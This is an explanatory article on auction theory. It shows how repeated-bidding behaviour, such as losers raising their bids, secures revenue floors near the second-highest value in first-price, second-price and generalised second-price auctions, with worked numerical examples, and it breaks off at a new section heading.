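# Revenue guarantees for repeated auctions: what simple bidding behaviour ensures when static equilibrium does not

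## Auctions, revenue and static equilibrium

In an auction, the buyers' bids decide who gets the item and what they pay. Auction theory studies how people bid under given rules and how much the seller earns as a result. Most of the classical work looks at one auction at a time and assumes that every bidder already bids as well as she can against the others. But many auctions, such as those for advertising space beside search results, run repeatedly with much the same bidders. For these, some researchers replace the classical assumption with a modest one about how bidders change their bids from one round to the next, and prove that the seller's revenue cannot stay below a certain level. Such a result is called a revenue guarantee. Its auction rules, and usually its benchmark for revenue, come from the classical theory.

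### Values, bids and auction rules

A bidder's value is the most she would pay for the item. Her bid is what she offers, which may well be less. If she wins and pays a price p, her utility is her value minus p; if she loses and pays nothing, it is zero. Revenue is the total the bidders pay the seller. Some sellers set a reserve price, the lowest price at which they will sell.

Early auction theory compared four formats. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes them and their uses. In an English auction, bids rise in the open until nobody will go higher. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it; the Aalsmeer flower auction in the Netherlands sells around 20 million flowers a day this way. In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed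 bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Governments often award contracts and mining leases this way. A second-price auction has the same rules, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 10, 7 and 4, the seller collects 10 under the first-price rule and 7 under the second-price rule.

Bidders bid different amounts under the two rules, so the seller does not necessarily give up 3 by choosing the second-price rule.

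### Truthful bidding in the second-price auction

William Vickrey, the economist who founded the formal theory, proposed the second-price rule in 1961 because it makes bidding easy. Suppose a bidder values the item at v and the highest bid among her rivals is p. If v is above p, she wants to win, and bidding v wins her the item at price p. Any other winning bid gets her the same price, since her own bid never sets what she pays. If v is below p, winning would cost her more than the item is worth to her, and bidding v keeps her out. Bidding v is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid, whatever her rivals do. Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) shows this with the same two cases.

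In a second-price auction, a bidder never gains by bidding something other than her value, and she may lose by it. Suppose her value is 10. If she bids 6 and the highest rival bid is 7, she misses a profit of 3. If she bids 13 and the highest rival bid is 12, she wins, pays 12 and loses 2.

The rule extends to sales with many possible outcomes, such as an assignment of several advertisers to several positions on a page. The extension is the VCG mechanism, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Bidders report a value for every outcome, the auctioneer picks the outcome with the highest total value, and each bidder pays the loss she causes the others:

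payment of bidder i = (the most the others could have had in total without her) − (what the others get in total at the chosen outcome).

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each bidder the value that the others lose because that bidder takes part. With one item this is the second-price rule, so the winner pays the runner-up's value and the losers pay nothing. Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy in the general version, but revenue can be zero even when bidders want different outcomes. *A Dynamic Axiomatic Approach to First-Price Auctions* (Hoy, Jain and Wilkens, 2013) gives an example with four bidders and two outcomes. Three bidders value the first outcome at 1 each, and the fourth values the second outcome at 2. The first outcome wins, 3 against 2. Without any one of its three supporters, it would still tie with the second outcome at 2, so no supporter's presence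 reduces the total value the others receive. No bidder pays anything, and the seller earns zero.

### Equilibrium

A bidder in a first-price auction has no dominant strategy. If she bids her full value, she gains nothing by winning. Bidding less raises her profit if she wins but lowers her chance of winning, and how much she should shade her bid (reduce it below her value) depends on what her rivals bid. Their best bids likewise depend on hers.

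The standard way out of this circle is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. It is a list of strategies, one for each bidder, such that no bidder gains by changing hers while the others keep theirs. Suppose two bidders have values of 10 and 6, both know this, and ties go to the one with the higher value. Both bidding 6 is then a Nash equilibrium. The winner earns 4 and would lose the item if she bid less, and the loser could win only by paying more than the item is worth to her.

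Bidders seldom know each other's values, though. For that case theorists use the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which rests on John Harsanyi's work of the late 1960s. A strategy is now a rule that turns any value a bidder might have into a bid. The theory supposes that each bidder's value comes at random from some probability distribution, that a bidder sees only her own value, and that everybody knows all the distributions. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, state the condition as follows. For every bidder i, every value she might have and every alternative bid b′,

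expected utility of i from the bid her rule prescribes ≥ expected utility of i from b′,

where the average runs over the rivals' possible values and the rivals stick to their rules.

Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, had already analysed auctions with an equilibrium of this form. Vickrey's definition assumes that a bidder can find out how the others bid, and mentions watching many plays of the game as one way to do so. Repetition therefore helps explain how bidders might learn what the equilibrium requires them to know, but the analysis itself concerns a single auction.

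When every bidder has a dominant strategy and plays it, the result is a dominant-strategy equilibrium. This is also a Nash equilibrium, but a more robust one, because no bidder needs to form beliefs about the others. "Static equilibrium" covers all of these notions, since each is a set of strategies for a single auction from which no bidder gains by deviating alone.

### Two bidders with uniform values

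The textbook example has two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the first-price auction, each bidder bids half her value in equilibrium.

To check this, suppose the rival bids half of hers. Her bid is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1/2, so a bid of b (up to 1/2) beats it with probability 2b. A bidder with value v who bids b expects

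(v − b) × 2b = 2vb − 2b².

The derivative with respect to b is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2. By symmetry, the same holds for the rival. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham do the same calculation in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*. With a value of 0.8, a bid of 0.4 wins 80% of the time and earns 0.4 when it wins, or 0.32 on average. A bid of 0.3 or 0.5 earns 0.30 on average.

The higher of two such values averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. In the first-price auction the seller collects half the higher value, which averages 1/3. In the second-price auction both bidders bid their values and the seller collects the lower one, which also averages 1/3. The two auctions earn the same average revenue in this case because first-price bidders shade their bids by just enough to cancel the second-price seller's apparent loss, which was 3 in the earlier example.

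Vickrey shows that with N bidders of this kind, each bids (N − 1)/N of her value in the first-price auction, and both formats earn (N − 1)/(N + 1) on average. With ten bidders, each would bid 90% of her value in the first-price auction, and either format would earn about 0.82 on average. But with two bidders, the variance of revenue is four times as high in the second-price auction as in the first-price auction.

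Average revenue is also equal for other distributions, provided that bidders are risk-neutral and their values are independent and come from the same distribution. This result is the revenue-equivalence theorem. When bidders' values come from different distributions, either auction rule can earn more. Vickrey studied a case where one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is a fixed number that both know. The first-price rule earns more on average if the fixed value is above roughly 0.43, and less if it is below.

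In the two-bidder example, the seller can raise expected revenue by running a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2, below which the item does not sell. A quarter of the time both values are under 1/2 and nothing sells. Half the time exactly one value is over 1/2, and that bidder pays the reserve. In the remaining quarter both are over 1/2, and the price is the lower value, which then averages 2/3. Expected revenue is therefore 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, up from 1/3. Hartline (2013) splits the cases the same way and reaches the same figure. No auction earns more in this setting, but the best reserve depends on how the values are distributed. More generally, Roughgarden (2016) notes in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* that different auctions do better on different sets of values, so ranking them by revenue requires a model of which values to expect.

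### The second-price benchmark

The second-price benchmark needs no such model. It is revenue equal to v2, where v1 is the highest value among the bidders and v2 is the second-highest.

The second-highest value, v2, is what a second-price auction earns when everyone bids their value, and it is about where an English auction stops, since only one interested bidder remains at that price. The stronger reason to use it as a benchmark is that a price below v2 is hard to justify as a stable outcome, because at least one losing bidder would gladly have paid more than the winner did. Hoy and colleagues describe the benchmark as the winner paying at least what any other bidder would have been willing to pay, and use that idea to extend it to auctions with many outcomes.

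The benchmark is the second-highest of the bidders' actual values, whereas the 1/3 in the example is an average over all the values that might have come up. With values of 100 and 10 the benchmark is 10, though a seller who knew the higher value could ask for nearly 100. The first-price equilibrium meets the benchmark on average, but revenue in any given auction can be well above or below it. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the bidders offer 0.4 and 0.3, so the seller gets 0.4 while the benchmark is 0.6. If the values are 0.8 and 0.2, the seller still gets 0.4, which is double the benchmark.

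### Predictions and guarantees

All the revenue figures so far are predictions from static analysis, in which the analyst assumes that everyone already bids optimally against everyone else, solves for the equilibrium and calculates the revenue. These predictions can be too high or too low, for instance if bidders are wrong about the distribution of values or if the auction has several equilibria, some with very low revenue. The assumption that bidders know enough about each other to bid this way looks especially weak in online advertising. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning in Repeated Auctions* that bidders there are often unaware of each other, although similar items are sold again and again.

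In repeated-play analysis, the auction is held many times, and the analyst states a rule for how bidders adjust and works out where the bids can go. Suppose the two bidders with values 0.8 and 0.6 meet every day and their values stay the same. The bidder with 0.6 keeps losing to a bid of 0.4. She can bid a little more the next day without knowing anything about distributions or even seeing the winning bid. Hoy and colleagues prove that if losers raise their bids quickly enough, a repeated first-price auction earns at least as much as a second-price auction, to within one bid step, once the bids have had time to climb. This holds even if the bids never settle.

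A revenue guarantee is a lower bound on revenue that holds for every behaviour satisfying a stated condition. The condition might be that losers are impatient, or that bidders have low regret, meaning that over time they do almost as well as they would have with the best fixed bid. The bound might be all or part of v2, the second-highest value. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) shows that first-price revenue is at least about 26% of v2 whenever no bidder would gain on average by switching to one fixed bid.

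A guarantee can be much easier to obtain than a prediction. If one bidder's value in the example is instead uniform up to 1 and the other's up to 2, the equilibrium bids already involve square roots, and for most pairs of unequal distributions no formula is known. Roughgarden and colleagues nonetheless bound the welfare of all these equilibria at once, without finding them, by considering one hypothetical bid. Welfare is the winner's value for the item, or equivalently the seller's revenue plus the bidders' utilities. If a bidder bids half her value, either she wins and earns the other half, or the selling price is at least half her value. Her utility from this bid is therefore at least half her value minus the price, and in equilibrium she does at least as well on average. Summing over the bidders and adding the price back as revenue shows that expected welfare is at least half the expected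 highest value. A more careful choice of hypothetical bid raises the half to about 63%. The proof uses only the fact that nobody can gain by deviating, so the same reasoning carries over to bidders who are still learning.

A guarantee this general gives only a floor on revenue. Actual revenue may be far higher, and the bound does not indicate by how much. The floor also drops as the condition on bidding gets weaker, because a weaker condition admits more kinds of behaviour and the worst of them sets the bound. Zhang (2026), in *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, measures this drop for bidders who share a single uncertain value. The paper compares the floor for bidders who make the best use of whatever they privately learn about the value with the floor for bidders who merely cannot gain by switching to one fixed bid, a standard that suits simple bidding software.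 The second floor is lower for any finite number of bidders, but the gap shrinks towards zero as more bidders join.

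## Why static equilibrium predicts revenue poorly

Static equilibrium can predict revenue poorly for several reasons, which vary by auction. Bidders in a first-price auction seldom have the information that equilibrium bidding requires. A second-price auction requires far less information, but some of its equilibria yield no revenue. An early auction for search advertising had no equilibrium in fixed bids, and bids rose and collapsed in cycles.

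### What a first-price bidder has to know

In the textbook case, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bidder with a value of 0.8 should bid 0.4 against one rival and 0.72 against nine. If she expects nine rivals but faces only one, she bids 0.72 and always wins, because the rival never bids above 0.5. She earns 0.08, whereas a bid of 0.4 would have earned 0.32 on average. If she expects one rival but faces nine, she bids 0.4 and wins about once in 1,500 auctions.

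A bidder in a first-price auction needs to know how many rivals she has, the distribution of their values and how they turn those values into bids. Vickrey considered this appraisal of the whole market a drawback of the first-price rule, because bidders spend time and money on it, and if some do it worse than others, the item may not go to the bidder who values it most. The task is hardest when bidders want the item for different purposes, because a bidder can then infer little about others' values from her own. In a second-price auction, she does not need to appraise the market.

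A bidder who knew all this would still have to work out the equilibrium. Vickrey noted that one always exists in this kind of auction, but that finding it involves "extremely difficult mathematics in all but the simplest cases". The equilibrium is complicated even in Vickrey's case of one known value and one uniform value. Suppose the known value is 0.8. If the bidder with that value always made the same bid, her rival would bid slightly more whenever that was profitable, and she would then want to change her bid. In equilibrium she has to pick her bid at random between 0.4 and 0.64, with precise probabilities, and a rival with a value v above 0.4 has to bid 0.8 − 0.16/v. Two real bidders seem unlikely to work this out by reasoning alone.

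Bidders might learn what equilibrium requires them to know by watching many auctions, but Vickrey's definition of equilibrium treats rivals' bidding rules as fixed while they learn. When all the bidders are learning at once, those rules keep changing. Hoy and colleagues conclude from such limits on information that equilibrium is "a highly questionable predictor" in auctions without dominant strategies.

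### The dispute over laboratory bids

Laboratory experiments involve much less guesswork because the experimenter sets the number of bidders and the distribution of values. In a typical experiment, each of four people receives a random value between one cent and $10 and submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder is paid the difference between her value and her bid in cash. If all four are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average earnings, the equilibrium bid is 75% of value.

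Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, review about ten years of their own experiments of this kind. Winning bids were significantly higher than the risk-neutral prediction, and subjects differed in how large a share of their value they bid. Cox and colleagues' main explanation is risk aversion: a cautious bidder gives up some profit in order to win more often. In their model, a profit of v − b gives a bidder a satisfaction of (v − b)^r, where r is 1 for a risk-neutral bidder and smaller for a cautious one. With N bidders, the equilibrium bid for all but the highest values is

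b = v × (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r).

With four bidders and r = 0.7, the predicted bid is 81% of value. Each bidder may have her own r. The model fits the data much better than the risk-neutral one, but a seller who uses it to forecast revenue has to know the bidders' attitudes to risk as well as their values.

The 1992 article is a reply to Harrison's *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (1989) and has the same title. Harrison argued that researchers should judge subjects by how much expected profit they lose through their bids, not by how far the bids are from the equilibrium. On that measure, Harrison found the evidence too weak to reject the simple equilibrium models.

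The objection works because a bidder's expected profit is nearly flat around her best bid. In the four-bidder experiment, if the three rivals bid 75% of their values, a subject with a value of $5 who bids $3.75 wins one time in eight and earns 15.6 cents on average. If she bids $4.00 or $3.50 instead, she earns about 15.2 cents. She has little reason to find and correct a mistake that costs her less than half a cent.

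Harrison applied this idea to bids from existing experiments and reported the median loss in three cases: everyone was risk-neutral, only the rivals were risk-averse, or everyone was risk-averse.

Cox and colleagues object to the median in particular. A median bid rarely wins, so changing it hardly matters, but the seller's revenue comes entirely from the highest bids. In the example, a subject with a value of $9 who bids 80% of it instead of 75% loses nearly five cents, about ten times as much as the subject with a value of $5. They also quote the economist Daniel Friedman, who pointed out that by Harrison's reasoning, even subjects who bid at random between zero and their value would seem to make negligible mistakes if there were at least four of them.

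In one series of experiments, subjects earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, compared with the $48.42 they would have earned from risk-neutral bidding. The difference probably overstates what any one subject could have gained by bidding less, because part of it came from her rivals' higher bids.

Raising the stakes is the most direct test of the flat-payoff explanation. If subjects overbid because mistakes cost them little, larger payoffs should lower their bids towards the risk-neutral level. Cox and colleagues tripled the payoffs and found no significant change in bids. In later experiments by Smith and Walker, with payoffs up to 20 times the usual size, bids moved slightly further above the risk-neutral level, though not significantly. The low cost of mistakes therefore does not explain the overbidding, but it may explain why a minority of subjects with very low values bid close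 to zero or even above their value.

Risk aversion is not the whole explanation either. The economists John Kagel and Alvin Roth, who also criticised the experiments, pointed to subjects who bid more than their value in auctions where bidding one's value is a dominant strategy regardless of risk aversion. Cox and colleagues had seen the same overbidding in their own work, and suggested that some people enjoy winning for its own sake.

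Harrison's point about flat payoffs matters to a seller even if it does not explain the overbidding, because the seller's revenue is not flat around the equilibrium. If the subject with a value of $5 bids 25 cents too high or too low, her expected profit changes by less than half a cent, but revenue changes by the full 25 cents when she wins. Bidders can therefore be very close to equilibrium in terms of their own earnings while revenue is well away from the forecast. In the laboratory the error favoured the seller, but the shape of the payoffs does not ensure that it will.

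### Second-price auctions that earn nothing

Bidders in a second-price auction do not need to know about each other, but the auction has many equilibria. *On Revenue in the Generalized Second Price Auction* (Lucier, Paes Leme and Tardos, 2012) gives a simple example in which two bidders value an item at 2 and 1 and bid 2 and 0. The winner pays nothing, and the loser could win only by bidding above 2 and paying 2 for an item worth 1 to her. Neither gains by changing her bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The seller earns zero, against a second-price benchmark of 1.

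The bidder with the lower value may even win. If she has a value of 1 and bids 10 while the other bids 0, the other would have to pay 10 to win the item. The same can happen with any number of bidders, as long as one bids very high and the rest bid 0.

Economists have a good reason to dismiss such equilibria. A losing bid of 0 is a dominated strategy, meaning that another bid never does worse and sometimes does better. The loser could instead bid her value, which would win her the item at a profit if the other bidder bid below that value. If no one makes dominated bids, everyone bids truthfully and the second-price auction earns v2. Forbidding only bids above value would not rule out the equilibrium with bids of 2 and 0, since neither bid exceeds the bidder's value.

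This remedy depends on bidders having a dominant strategy, and they have none in the generalised second-price (GSP) auction, the best-known extension of the second-price auction. Search engines sell several advertising positions on each page of results, and ads in higher positions get more clicks. In a GSP auction for these positions, advertisers bid an amount per click and take positions in the order of their bids. Each pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser just below her. In 2005 this auction brought in over 98% of Google's revenue of $6.14 billion.

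*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) shows why truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy in that auction. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2, and compete for two positions that get 200 and 199 clicks an hour. If all three bid their values, the $10 advertiser takes the top position, pays $4 a click and earns (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200. By bidding $3 she would drop to the second position, pay $2 a click and earn (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592.

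Since low bids can be sensible in this auction, zero revenue is harder to rule out. Lucier and colleagues describe three advertisers with values between 1 and 2, each knowing only her own. The top position gets 1 click, and the other two get half a click each. One advertiser bids her value and the others bid zero. An advertiser with value v who bids zero gets half a click free, which is worth v/2 to her. The top position would cost her at least 1 and leave her at most v − 1, which is no more than v/2, so she has no reason to raise her bid. The search engine therefore earns nothing, while the VCG mechanism would earn 0.75 on average. Her bid of zero is also not dominated, because with any positive bid she might have to pay a rival's bid for the second position, when the third would have given her the same half click free.

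A reserve price solves the problem in this example. If the search engine refuses bids below 1, all three advertisers can still afford to take part, and the search engine collects at least 2. Lucier and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose advertisers' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that distribution belongs to a broad class that includes the uniform, normal and exponential. Then a suitable reserve price secures at least a sixth of the best achievable expected revenue in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium. This guarantee is still part of static theory, but it doesn't depend on predicting which equilibrium the bidders will reach.

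### Half the VCG revenue, less one payment

Without a reserve price, the guarantee is weaker and assumes that advertisers know each other's values and that nobody bids above her own. Lucier and colleagues show that, under these conditions, every Nash equilibrium of the GSP auction earns at least half of what the VCG mechanism would collect from every advertiser except the one with the highest value.

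The half comes from a gap between what an advertiser pays for a position and what a rival would have to pay to take it. The occupant pays the next bid down. A rival moving up from below has to beat the occupant's own bid, and would pay that amount. Write c for the clicks in a position, b for the bid of the advertiser there and v for her value. If the advertiser in position k does not want to move up one place, then

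c(k−1) × b(k−1) ≥ [c(k−1) − c(k)] × v(k) + c(k) × b(k+1).

This gives a lower bound on the bid one place above hers in terms of the bid one place below. Applying the inequality repeatedly down the page therefore skips every other position and includes only about half the terms in the VCG payments. The full proof first sorts the advertisers by value.

The factor of one half cannot be improved. Suppose there are 100 advertisers, of whom 99 value a click at 1 and one values it at 0.01. Of the 100 positions, 98 get one click each, one gets 0.99 and the last gets none. If the 99 bid 0.01 and the remaining advertiser bids zero, nobody gains by changing their bid. The auction earns 0.98, while the VCG mechanism would earn 1.96.

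With a single position, only one advertiser pays anything under the VCG mechanism, so leaving out one payment reduces the bound to zero, as in the case of the bids of 2 and 0. The guarantee is useful only where VCG revenue comes from many advertisers. GSP revenue can also be much higher than VCG revenue. If two advertisers value a click at 100 and 1, and the positions get 1 click and 0.99 clicks, the VCG mechanism earns 0.01, but the GSP auction has an equilibrium in which both bid 1 and revenue is 1.

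### Ruling out equilibria by thinking about repetition

Edelman and colleagues get a much higher revenue floor by asking which equilibria would survive in practice. Advertisers can change their bids at any time, so the auction is a repeated game. Repeated games have an enormous number of equilibria because players can sustain almost any arrangement, including collusion, by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. Edelman and colleagues set these equilibria aside as too complicated for advertisers to carry out, and ask where bids could settle if advertisers used only simple tactics and had learned each other's values over time.

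One simple tactic is for an advertiser to raise her bid a little without overtaking anyone. She pays the same as before, but the advertiser directly above her pays more. The most that advertiser can do in return is drop just below her, so that the two swap places. If she would like the swap, this threat doesn't deter her, and the bids will change. The bids settle only when no advertiser wants to trade places with the one above her at the price that advertiser is paying. Edelman and colleagues call a Nash equilibrium with this property locally envy-free.

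Suppose that, in the example with the $10, $4 and $2 advertisers, the two positions get 200 and 100 clicks an hour. Bids of $10, $2 and $0 are a Nash equilibrium. The $2 advertiser has no position, and she would gain nothing by taking one because she would have to pay $2 a click. But she can squeeze the $4 advertiser, who pays nothing for 100 clicks an hour, by raising her own bid. She would prefer the $4 advertiser's position at its current price, so she has a reason to keep raising her bid until it reaches $2. The $4 advertiser then pays $2 a click, and has the same reason to squeeze the $10 advertiser until her own bid reaches $3. At that point she earns $200 an hour and would earn the same in the top position at $3 a click, so the squeezing stops.

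| Outcome | Bids | Top position pays | Second position pays | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSP, Nash equilibrium with the lowest revenue | $10, $2, $0 | $400 | $0 | $400 |
| GSP, locally envy-free equilibrium with the lowest revenue | $10, $3, $2 | $600 | $200 | $800 |
| GSP, everyone bids her value | $10, $4, $2 | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |
| VCG mechanism | $10, $4, $2 | $600 | $200 | $800 |

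The lowest locally envy-free revenue here equals the VCG revenue, and Edelman and colleagues prove that this is always so. In the locally envy-free equilibrium that is worst for the search engine, every advertiser pays what she would pay under the VCG mechanism. With a single position, local envy-freeness means that the losing advertiser bids at least her value, which removes the zero-revenue equilibria.

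How far to trust this floor depends on whether bids settle in this way. Edelman and colleagues offer some support with an imaginary auction in which a price clock rises and advertisers drop out one at a time. It has a unique equilibrium in continuous strategies, with VCG payoffs, even when advertisers do not know each other's values. They also cite the economist Hal Varian, who found that locally envy-free equilibria fit Google's prices reasonably well. Lucier and colleagues are more sceptical, calling the case for choosing these equilibria informal and noting that no strong theoretical model explains the choice. Edelman and colleagues describe squeezing as something bidders do over time, but use it only to pick among static equilibria. They do not prove that bids adjust to the equilibria they pick, and the floor does not apply before bids get there.

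### Bids that never settled

The GSP auction replaced the generalised first-price (GFP) auction, in which bids could not settle. GoTo, later Overture and then part of Yahoo!, began selling search advertising by GFP auction in 1997. Advertisers took positions in the order of their bids, and each paid her own bid for every click.

Edelman and colleagues use the same three advertisers, with positions that get 200 and 100 clicks, to show how bids can cycle. The $4 advertiser can secure the second position by bidding $2.01, just above the $2 advertiser's value. The $10 advertiser then needs to bid only $2.02 for the top position. The $4 advertiser bids $2.03 to take it, the $10 advertiser answers with $2.04, and the bids keep rising. At around $3.00, the $4 advertiser does as well with 100 clicks at $2.01 as with 200 at the higher price, so she drops back to $2.01. The $10 advertiser then cuts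 her bid to $2.02, and the bids start rising again.

The auction therefore has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each bidder settles on a single bid. A first-price auction for one item with known values avoids this problem because the loser pays nothing, so she saves no money by lowering her bid. In the GFP auction, the advertiser who loses the top position still pays her own bid for the second, so she can save money by lowering it. Hoy and colleagues attribute the problem to the single bid per click, and show that a pure equilibrium would have existed if advertisers could have bid a different price for each position.

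Revenue then depends on who can react fastest. Suppose the $10 advertiser has software that adjusts her bid at once, while the other two can change theirs only once a day. The $4 advertiser gains nothing by bidding more than $2.01, because the software will always outbid her. The search engine gets at most $2.02 a click, and this would not rise even if the $10 and $4 advertisers valued clicks far more.

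The cycles are clear in Overture's records. Ostrovsky and Edelman, in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, studied all the bids for 1,000 of Overture's top keywords between June 2002 and June 2003. Some advertisers used bidding software that raised a bid one cent at a time to reach the best position within the advertiser's limit, and lowered it whenever it could do so without losing rank. When two such programs competed, the top bids climbed gradually until one reached its limit, then fell suddenly to just above the third-highest bid and climbed again. Ostrovsky and Edelman found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords and most of the year.

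They then estimated what the VCG mechanism would have earned from the same advertisers. This required the advertisers' values, which nobody had recorded, so they assumed that no advertiser bids above her value and used each one's highest bid in a week as her value for that week. For keywords with at least ten bidders on average, the VCG mechanism would have earned about 7% more than Overture did, or 9% more if all keywords drew equal numbers of clicks. Across all keywords, it would have earned 34% less.

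Ostrovsky and Edelman describe all these figures as lower bounds on VCG revenue. An advertiser's highest bid may well be below her value, and higher values would have meant higher VCG payments. By this estimate, Overture lost at least 7% on popular keywords. The 34% does not show that the GFP auction did better on the rest, because the method understates values the most when an advertiser has few competitors and so little need to bid near her value.

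But the bound also assumes that advertisers would have bid truthfully as soon as the rules changed. Edelman and colleagues warn that advertisers used to shading their bids might be slow to stop, in which case VCG revenue would have been lower. The bound assumes too that values stayed the same all week. If they varied, combining each advertiser's peak overstates the competition at any one time. The 7% is also a comparison with VCG revenue, so it does not measure how far first-price revenue fell short of an equilibrium. The GFP auction had no pure equilibrium.

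Google introduced its version of the GSP auction in February 2002, and Overture later followed. The new rule made small bid adjustments less rewarding, but rankings kept changing. Ostrovsky and Edelman recorded the top ad for ten keywords about every seven minutes from 23 March to 4 April 2005. On both Google and Yahoo! the median time before the top ad changed was 14 minutes, though there were exceptions, such as "car rent" on Yahoo!, where Travelocity stayed on top throughout. Without data on the bids, they could not be certain that bidding cycles caused the changes, but advertisers' values are unlikely to shift every quarter of an hour. This is evidence against assuming that bids settle into a locally envy-free equilibrium, at least for these keywords.

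### A single item with known values

Static theory predicts revenue much better when there is a single item and bidders know each other's values. In every pure equilibrium of the first-price auction, revenue is then at least the second-highest value, v2, because at any lower price some losing bidder could outbid the winner at a profit.

The price can exceed v2 only if a losing bidder bids more than the item is worth to her, which is a dominated bid. Without that bid, the winner would lower her own until the price was within the smallest allowed step of v2. The first-price auction has no zero-revenue equilibria when v2 is above zero, whereas the second-price auction guarantees the same minimum price of v2 only if bidders avoid dominated bids.

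The revenue floor disappears once bidders are unsure of each other's values. In the textbook equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 0.6 who loses to a bid of 0.4 would have been happy to pay 0.5, but in a single auction she learns the winning bid too late to raise her own.

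## How impatient losers hold up the price of a single item

In a repeated first-price auction, a loser can raise her bid in the next round, and the simplest guarantee Hoy and colleagues give relies on her doing so. If losers raise their bids before winners cut theirs, the price comes within one bid step of the second-highest value, v2, after a limited number of bid changes, and never falls below that level afterwards.

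A bidder can follow this behaviour if she knows her own value, her own bid and whether she won. She doesn't need the information about rivals that equilibrium bidding requires.

### The climb to 7

Suppose Ann values the item at 10 in every round and Beth values it at 7. Bids are whole numbers, and ties go to whoever won the previous round. Ann opens at 3 and Beth at 2. Neither ever bids more than her value. Bids change one at a time, by 1, and for simplicity one changes in every round.

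Ann wins the first round and pays 3. Beth has lost while bidding less than the item is worth to her, so she raises her bid. Ann leaves hers alone because she is winning. When Beth's bid passes Ann's, they swap roles.

| Round | Change | Ann's bid | Beth's bid | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening bids | 3 | 2 | Ann | 3 |
| 2 | Beth raises | 3 | 3 | Ann (tie) | 3 |
| 3 | Beth raises | 3 | 4 | Beth | 4 |
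| 4 | Ann raises | 4 | 4 | Beth (tie) | 4 |
| 5 | Ann raises | 5 | 4 | Ann | 5 |
| 6 | Beth raises | 5 | 5 | Ann (tie) | 5 |
| 7 | Beth raises | 5 | 6 | Beth | 6 |
| 8 | Ann raises | 6 | 6 | Beth (tie) | 6 |
| 9 | Ann raises | 7 | 6 | Ann | 7 |
| 10 | Beth raises | 7 | 7 | Ann (tie) | 7 |

The price reaches 7, the second-highest value, in round 9. Beth still loses the item, but her last raise stops Ann from getting it for less.

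The opening bids affect how high the price climbs. If Ann had opened with 2 and Beth with 3, Beth would have reached 7 first. Ann would have matched her, lost the tie and raised her bid to 8, so the seller would have collected 8.

### Why Beth stops at 7

Beth has lost round 10, but she has no reason to raise her bid again. Winning at 7 would earn her nothing, and if she bid 8, she would either lose or pay 1 more than the item is worth to her.

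Hoy and colleagues therefore compare the profit a bidder gets with the profit she asked for, which is her value minus her bid. Beth values the item at 7, so when she bids 5, she asks for a profit of 2. If she doesn't get the item, she gets less than she asked for and is dissatisfied. When she bids 7, she asks for no profit and gets exactly that whether or not she wins, so they count her as a winner even in rounds when Ann gets the item.

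The argument fails without this condition. If Beth still counted as a dissatisfied loser at 7, she would have to bid 8, then 9, and Ann would have to respond until both were bidding more than the item was worth to them. The bidding stops because each bidder has a price at which she is content to lose.

### After the climb

Once both are satisfied, either may try for a better deal. Suppose Ann cuts her bid from 7 to 6. Beth, still bidding 7, now wins and pays 7. Ann is dissatisfied and raises her bid to 7, but Beth wins the tie because she won the previous round. Ann then bids 8 and wins. Later she tries 7 again and wins the tie as the previous winner.

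The prices in the four rounds are 7, 7, 8 and 7. If Ann never stops testing, these rounds repeat, the seller earns 7.25 per round on average, and Beth wins half of the rounds although she values the item less than Ann does. Testing reduces Ann's earnings over four rounds to 5, from the 12 she would have earned by staying at 7. Once she has learned that 6 loses, she has a reason to cut her bid less often, but the guarantee does not depend on her learning this.

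Beth may experiment too. If she cuts her bid from 7 to 6, she is asking for a profit of 1 and not getting it, so she soon goes back to 7. Ann can't cut her bid in the meantime, because a dissatisfied bidder moves first, so the price doesn't change.

So the price stays at 7 or 8 for good, although neither the price nor the winner need ever settle.

The argument for any number of bidders has three steps.

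1. As long as somebody is dissatisfied, the only bids that change are those that go up. Nobody bids above her value, so there is a limit to how often this can happen. Ann has 7 steps between her opening bid and her value, and Beth has 5, so everyone is satisfied after at most 12 raises. In the example it takes 9.
2. When everyone is satisfied, every bidder without the item is bidding her full value. The winner is bidding at least as much as the highest of these, so the price is at least v2.
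3. A bidder cuts her bid only when everyone is satisfied. If the winner cuts, the runner-up's bid of v2 is still there to support the price. If a losing bidder cuts, the winner's bid is still there. Any dissatisfied bidder then raises her bid before anyone else can cut, and raises cannot bring the price down.

The allowance of one bid step is there because a bidder's value may fall between two permitted bids. If Beth's value were 7.50, she would have to stop at 7, and Ann could win at that price. A smaller step makes the floor more exact, but the price may rise more slowly. With steps of 0.10 and the original values, the limit would be 120 raises instead of 12.

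The third step also requires bids to change one at a time, as they do in Hoy and colleagues' model. If Ann and Beth both cut their bids from 7 to 6 at the same moment, the price is 6 until Beth raises her bid again.

### If winners cut while losers wait

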